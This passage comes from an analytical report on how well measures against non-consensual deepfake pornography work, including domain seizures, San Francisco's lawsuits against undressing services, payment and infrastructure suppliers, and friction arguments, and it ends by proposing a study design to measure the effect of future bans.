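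None of these announcements includes traffic figures from before and after. However, Shultz already had a baseline from July 2026, when he searched 160 domains for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. He found 138 women and nine men whom the sites depicted in or otherwise associated with deepfake pornography. When the Manhattan office later seized eight of those domains, exposure ended for 19 members.

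If all 19 were among the 147, the seizure cleared about 13 percent of them, the clearest benefit measured from any seizure. That benefit is limited to what strangers can find, since the people who ran the sites may still have the images. Shultz's published figures also don't include a later search for the 19 names elsewhere.

In an earlier seizure, the authorities took over one prolific domain, but more than a month later Google still returned 47 records from it. The pages no longer worked, but a person who searched for a politician could still see her name beside the name of a pornographic site. Search engines could fix this quickly, and it would be easy to check whether they had.

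Shultz also compared countries and found that politicians from those with deepfake laws were no less exposed. He attributes this to a failure of enforcement rather than to the laws themselves, but the comparison can't show whether he is right. The websites are available worldwide, so an Italian law has little effect on a site run from another country, and parliaments may pass such laws sooner where their members have already been targeted.

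Only one of the members the search found had a likeness and a downloadable model on Hugging Face. The search covered mainly pornographic sites, so it would have missed most adapters.

### Undressing services after the lawsuits

Services that undress people in photographs have faced more legal action than any other part of this trade. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 of the most visited ones. The city attorney claimed ten closures in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, but described the ten more cautiously in ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, as either offline or no longer accessible in California. Any that block only Californians may still have most of their customers.

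The city put traffic to the 16 sites at 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. For October 2025, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites. These figures do not establish that traffic fell by two thirds, because the two lists contain different sites, the counts may use different methods, and operators can move customers to new addresses, phone apps or chat bots that neither count includes. Indicator's comparison within its own list is more reliable, and it shows a rise of 4 percent in six months.

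San Francisco had sued the operators of 22 nudifier services by February 2026 (Mantzarlis 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). One of the original defendants settled for $100,000 and agreed to leave the business. The settlement may matter to a single operator, but *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis 2025) estimated that the whole trade could be worth up to $36 million a year.

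Advertising bans haven't had a fair test, because the adverts keep running. Indicator found more than 25,000 of them on Meta's platforms in 2025. Restrictions on sign-in services haven't had a fair test either. Apple and Discord closed some developer accounts in 2024 after WIRED asked about undressing sites that used their sign-in services, and WIRED had also found Google's sign-in on 16 such sites. In late 2025, users could still log in with a Google account on six of the ten leading sites.

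Payment companies have at least visibly changed how these services take money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reports in *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that many sites display familiar card logos but send the payment through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some also accept a chat app's own currency, which customers buy through Apple's or Google's store. Prices start at about $1 an image, so any extra cost to the operators hasn't made the product expensive.

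ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* describes a burst of apparently automated adverts in 2023 using the names of popular tools that no longer worked. Whoever placed them evidently expected people to keep searching for a defunct tool and accept a replacement, which is a small clue to what customers do when a service shuts down.

Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, which draws on monitoring from August 2025 to March 2026, calls the services "tenacious and adaptive" despite regulation and moderation. This is consistent with the flat traffic. But neither source shows what would have happened without the lawsuits. Steady traffic might be a modest success, since the tools were getting better and cheaper at the time.

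### Who keeps the sites online?

MrDeepfakes disappeared when one supplier left, so suppliers are an attractive target. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale mapped these suppliers in *The Backbone of Abuse*, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2026. They examined 400 web addresses found through keyword searches and alerts in February and March. Eighty-eight hosted AI-generated intimate images of people who hadn't consented, and 38 of those existed solely to host such images.

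The researchers then used web-analysis tools to see which companies supplied each site. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives the counts for the 38 dedicated sites:

| Service | Leading supplier | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Directing a typed address to the site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 identifications |
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 identifications |
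| Delivering pages to visitors | Cloudflare | 34 of 54 identifications |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 identifications |
| Registering the address | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Email | Proton | 6 of 19 identifications |

(An "identification" is one supplier on one site, and a site can have several.)

A decision by one company at any of these points could affect most of the sites at once. The table doesn't show that the companies favour such customers, because Cloudflare and Google also supply a large part of the ordinary web and the counts include no comparison with ordinary sites. Cloudflare also often sits between visitors and a site's real host, so a tool that reports Cloudflare as the host may have missed the company that stores the files.

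Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reports the companies' replies. Google said it couldn't investigate without the names of the sites, which researchers withhold to avoid sending visitors to them. Researchers could instead send the list privately to each supplier. Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton didn't answer. A WordPress spokesperson objected to its inclusion because anyone can install its free software, which runs many of the sites, without the organisation's involvement. That objection is fair for the software, but a related company sells hosting under the same name.

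*The Backbone of Abuse* identifies services that the 38 sites depend on, but it doesn't test whether withdrawing a service from some sites reduces abuse compared with the rest. Some services are far easier to replace than others. A site can get a new security certificate for free within minutes, but finding a company willing to store and deliver tens of thousands of videos of this kind may take longer. Cloudflare can act when it chooses to. Novaknown cites Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025, which lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains.

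### Does extra effort put casual users off?

Defenders of nearly every measure against likeness adapters, from takedowns to protective perturbations, eventually resort to arguing that extra effort won't stop a determined abuser but may deter everyone else.

The effort that matters is that of the easiest route still open. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the costs in time, money and trouble of every way to make the picture, a user faces

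$$c=\min(c_1,c_2,c_3,\dots)$$

and gives up only if $c$ is more than the picture is worth to them. A ban on likeness adapters raises one of these costs. For somebody who wants a nude picture of a classmate, an undressing service at $1 an image was probably cheaper already, so the ban leaves $c$ where it was. For someone who wants a long, consistent series of an actress, the adapter may have been the easiest route, and the ban does raise $c$.

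Friction can also greatly reduce the number of victims while barely reducing the number of images. Suppose 100 people make these images. Ninety are casual users who each make two images of a different woman they know, and ten are enthusiasts who each make 200 images of the same ten actresses. Together they make 2,180 images of 100 women. If every casual user gives up, the number of images falls by 8 percent, but the number of women depicted falls by 90 percent. A researcher who counted posts on a forum for enthusiasts would see no change.

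Evidence from other fields is mixed, and some of the strongest suggests that friction does not reduce abuse. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* reviews several such cases. In 2018, two large American sites for sex advertising closed within weeks of new laws against trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found that adverts and visitors on offshore sites rose significantly within months, and that the closures had no apparent effect on violence against women. The review cites similar findings for extremist forums, illegal drug markets and services that sell cyberattacks. But some bans imposed by social media platforms, including Reddit's 2015 ban of hateful communities, reduced activity and abuse on those platforms.

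These comparisons apply only in part. People who sell sex or drugs for a living have a strong reason to find another site, which a bored sixteen-year-old lacks. Reddit's users are a closer match for him, but those results come from the platform that imposed the ban, where a drop is least surprising.

The MrDeepfakes data offer a more direct test, because friction should reduce the number of newcomers. Forum A instead gained 111 newly active contributors a week. However, the researchers counted an account as newly active if it had posted nothing there in the previous two months, so the figure may include MrDeepfakes veterans who moved to Forum A as well as beginners.

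The argument that friction deters casual users would be much weaker if all the easy routes became harder at once and just as many first-time users still made images. No such change has happened, but a weaker test is possible now. ISD traced more than 5.7 million visits to undressing sites and apps to mainstream social media, chiefly YouTube, X, Reddit and Facebook. If those companies removed the links and total visits barely fell, casual users would be much more persistent than the argument assumes.

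### Why so few people have measured it

Part of the explanation is what researchers choose to work on. Qiwei and colleagues reviewed 39 highly cited defence papers and found that none built anything for non-consensual intimate images, which suggests that the field has mostly worried about deception. Their method limits how far that finding generalises. They searched Google Scholar for words such as "detection", "forensics" and "watermark" together with "deepfake", "fake image" or "diffusion". From the 965 results, they kept papers from leading conferences or with more than 80 citations, took the 100 most cited and removed the irrelevant ones.

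The review's search terms did not cover personalisation, so it would have found papers on immunisation or protective perturbations only by chance. Those papers describe attempts to stop a model from learning a face, and some are explicitly concerned with sexual images. The review therefore supports a claim about detection and watermarking, not about every technical defence. But the omitted papers don't show that any defence reduces abuse either. They measure face matches and picture quality in a laboratory, where a lower score shows at best that abuse would take more effort.

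Other obstacles to measuring whether interventions work have little to do with priorities. Researchers can't ethically run a trial that gives an undressing tool to half the volunteers. The Stanford researchers found that testing for child abuse material is legally risky even for the companies that build the models. The companies with the best records of what people request have little reason to publish them. Closures usually come without warning, so by the time anyone thinks to collect baseline data, it is too late.

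### A study for the next ban

Most of the data a good study needs is public and cheap to collect, if someone starts early. A small team could start recording weekly uploads and downloads of likeness adapters on the main hosts now, and wait for one of the hosts to change its rules.

Adapters of fictional characters make a sensible comparison group, because a ban on real people doesn't touch them but a payment crisis or a popular new base model affects both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly downloads of likeness adapters across all hosts fall from 100,000 to 40,000 while those of fictional characters fall from 100,000 to 80,000. Then

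$$\frac{40{,}000/100{,}000}{80{,}000/100{,}000}=0.5$$

and the ban has roughly halved downloads, instead of cutting them by 60 percent as the raw figures suggest. The count has to cover every host that the team can find. Otherwise it would treat a file that moved as a file that vanished. The team should also check whether banned uploaders turned to cartoon characters, which would inflate the comparison group and exaggerate the effect.

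Downloads measure only access. To get closer to measuring images, the team could count posts on Forum A, where most threads are about one named person. Wagner and Cetinic's list identifies thousands of people who had adapters on Civitai. A program could count new posts about each of them before and after a deletion, and compare them with posts about equally popular people who never had an adapter. It would store only numbers and coded names, never pictures. If posts about the first group fell relative to the second, deleting the files probably reduced what people made or shared. The team would also have to report the total number of new posts, in case users had merely switched from one actress to another.

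None of this would capture abuse of private individuals, which has to be measured by survey. If 6 percent of young people have experienced this abuse and an intervention brings that down to 5 percent, the surveys before and after would each need about 8,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They should ask about the past year, because the share of people who have ever been abused can hardly fall. The annual rate would be lower than the lifetime rate, so the samples would have to be even larger. A national health or school survey that already reaches that many teenagers could add the question at little cost.

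The team should publish its plan before any ban, including which result it would treat as a failure. It should then keep counting for at least a year to see whether people still train new adapters.
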